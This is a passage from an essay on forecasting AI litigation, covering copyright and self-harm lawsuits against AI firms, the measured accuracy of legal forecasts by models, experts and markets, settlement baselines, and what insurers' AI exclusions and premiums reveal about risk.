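A forecaster who drew only the narrower conclusions that companies with pirated books in their files were exposed, and that more owners would sue, would have looked right on both. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) counted 51 copyright suits against AI companies in October 2025, and its map from July 2026 apparently shows 128. Plaintiffs filed eight new AI copyright suits in November 2026 (Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*), three of them over books allegedly pirated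 to train Grok (Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*). The music publishers, whose 2023 suit against Anthropic covered about 500 works, filed a second in January 2026 and centered it on songs "taken from notorious pirate sites", as they told Music Business Worldwide. Alsup's ruling had already pointed plaintiffs toward piracy, but the $1.5 billion settlement showed how much such a claim could be worth.

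The same thing happened with chatbots and self-harm. Character.AI and Google settled with several families in January 2026, and in October Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that had helped bring the first of those suits, filed three new suits against OpenAI. The new suits will probably join a coordinated group of ChatGPT product liability cases in San Francisco. A settlement by one company is therefore a fairly good reason to expect more claims against its competitors, but a much weaker reason to expect those competitors to settle soon.

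The best forecasts came from people who read the court calendar. In October 2025, ChatGPT Is Eating the World correctly predicted no further summary judgment rulings on fair use in AI training until summer 2026 at the earliest. In February 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) correctly predicted that final answers were unlikely that year.

### How accurate legal forecasts are

Researchers have scored predictions about the US Supreme Court far more than any other kind of legal forecast. For the 2002 term, Theodore Ruger, Andrew Martin and colleagues compared a simple statistical model with a group of legal experts. The model predicted 75% of the cases correctly and the experts 59%. Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman later built a model that predicted 70% of cases correctly over nearly two centuries. They then combined the guesses of thousands of players in an online tournament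 and reached 81%. Always guessing that the Court will reverse the lower court is right roughly two times in three, which makes these figures less impressive.

Prediction markets now take large bets on the Supreme Court's best-known cases. After the justices heard the challenge to President Trump's emergency tariffs in November 2025, traders put the chance that the tariffs would survive at roughly 30%. The Court struck them down in February 2026, which gives that forecast a Brier score of about 0.09. One case can't show whether a market is well calibrated, which would mean that events it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

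Language models have had similar success, though there is some doubt about what the tests measure. In 2024 the lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave the briefs in 37 Supreme Court cases to Claude 3 Opus, since surpassed by newer models. It reached the same result as the Court in 27 of them, or 73%. But Unikowsky had asked it to decide the cases rather than predict the rulings, and a model that applies the law well may still predict judges' decisions poorly. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran showed the difference in *Judge AI* (2025), which repeated with GPT-4o an experiment on a war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier run with human judges. The model followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was, while the human judges had done the reverse.

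Many published accuracy figures for predicting court judgments are too high. In 2023, Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride reviewed more than 150 papers on the subject and found that only about 7% actually predicted judgments. Most of the others used text that courts had written after they knew the result. Testing a language model on old cases raises a related problem, because its training data may include the outcomes.

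Settlements are harder to score, and few people have tried, but a forecaster can calculate a baseline to beat. If a share p of similar cases ends one way, someone who always forecasts p will have an average Brier score of p(1 − p). This baseline is 0.13 for New York injury claims, where lawyers reported settlements in 84% of cases, and 0.22 for securities suits that ended in 2025, about a third of them by settlement. A score of 0.15 would therefore be worse than the baseline for the New York claims but very good for the securities suits.

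The finding that 56% of lawyers reached their minimum goal suggests that their predictions could be improved. One simple way to do this is to get a second opinion. Jonas Jacobson and colleagues (2011) had lawyers estimate verdicts in real civil cases, then showed them another lawyer's estimate. The average of the two estimates was more accurate than one alone, but the lawyers tended to stay too close to their own.

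Forecasts about AI lawsuits seem to have no published track record. Real-money prediction markets have concentrated on disputes with a famous litigant, such as Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI. Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, has hosted questions about the *New York Times* case. Few people trade on most questions like these, so one enthusiast can move the price. A forecaster should also check how a settlement would affect the question's resolution before reading the price as a chance of winning.

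### Insurers' exclusions and prices

Insurers make forecasts too, and they lose money when they are wrong. In late 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from their policies. Berkley's version would have excluded almost any use of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion yet. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the industry, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

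These exclusions are evidence that insurers are uncertain and fear linked claims, rather than a forecast that AI companies will lose in court. Insurers can cover likely losses if they know how to price them, as they do for car accidents. They are much more afraid of losses that arrive together. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not a fault in a widely used model that caused 10,000 losses at once. Because the exclusions apply to whole classes of customers, their likelihood ratio for any particular company is close to 1.

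They also say little about copyright. Standard American liability policies already excluded most copyright claims, apart from those over advertising.

Insurance prices for individual companies would be more useful. Suppose an insurer charges a premium of 6% of the cover and expects to pay out 60% of its premiums, so it expects claims equal to 3.6% of the cover. If any claim would use up the whole cover, the insurer puts the chance of one at 3.6%. If a typical claim would use a quarter of it, the chance is about 14%. Like a settlement, the price reflects both the probability of a loss and its size.

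An insurance price has an advantage over a settlement as a clue to hidden hazards, because the company has to answer the insurer's questions before it gets cover. The insurer may be able to cancel the policy if it later finds a serious false answer, so a company that knows of a danger must either disclose it and pay more or hide it and risk having no cover when claims arrive. Martin Boyer and Léa Stern found evidence in Canada that insurers learn something this way. Companies that paid more for each dollar of directors' and officers' cover when they went public had worse share returns over the following year.

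Outsiders rarely see these insurance prices, and for the largest AI developers there may be little market to observe. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though some people disputed the figure. That is a fifth of what Anthropic paid to settle with authors. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to pay future claims. A developer that sets money aside this way may expect large losses, or may have been unable to buy enough insurance.

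Smaller companies are a more promising source of evidence. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sells cover for AI agents that pass its audit. If these insurers published their rates, a forecaster could look for chatbot makers with similar sales but different rates, and ask why they differ. The difference would appear before anyone was hurt, while a settlement comes only after someone has sued.
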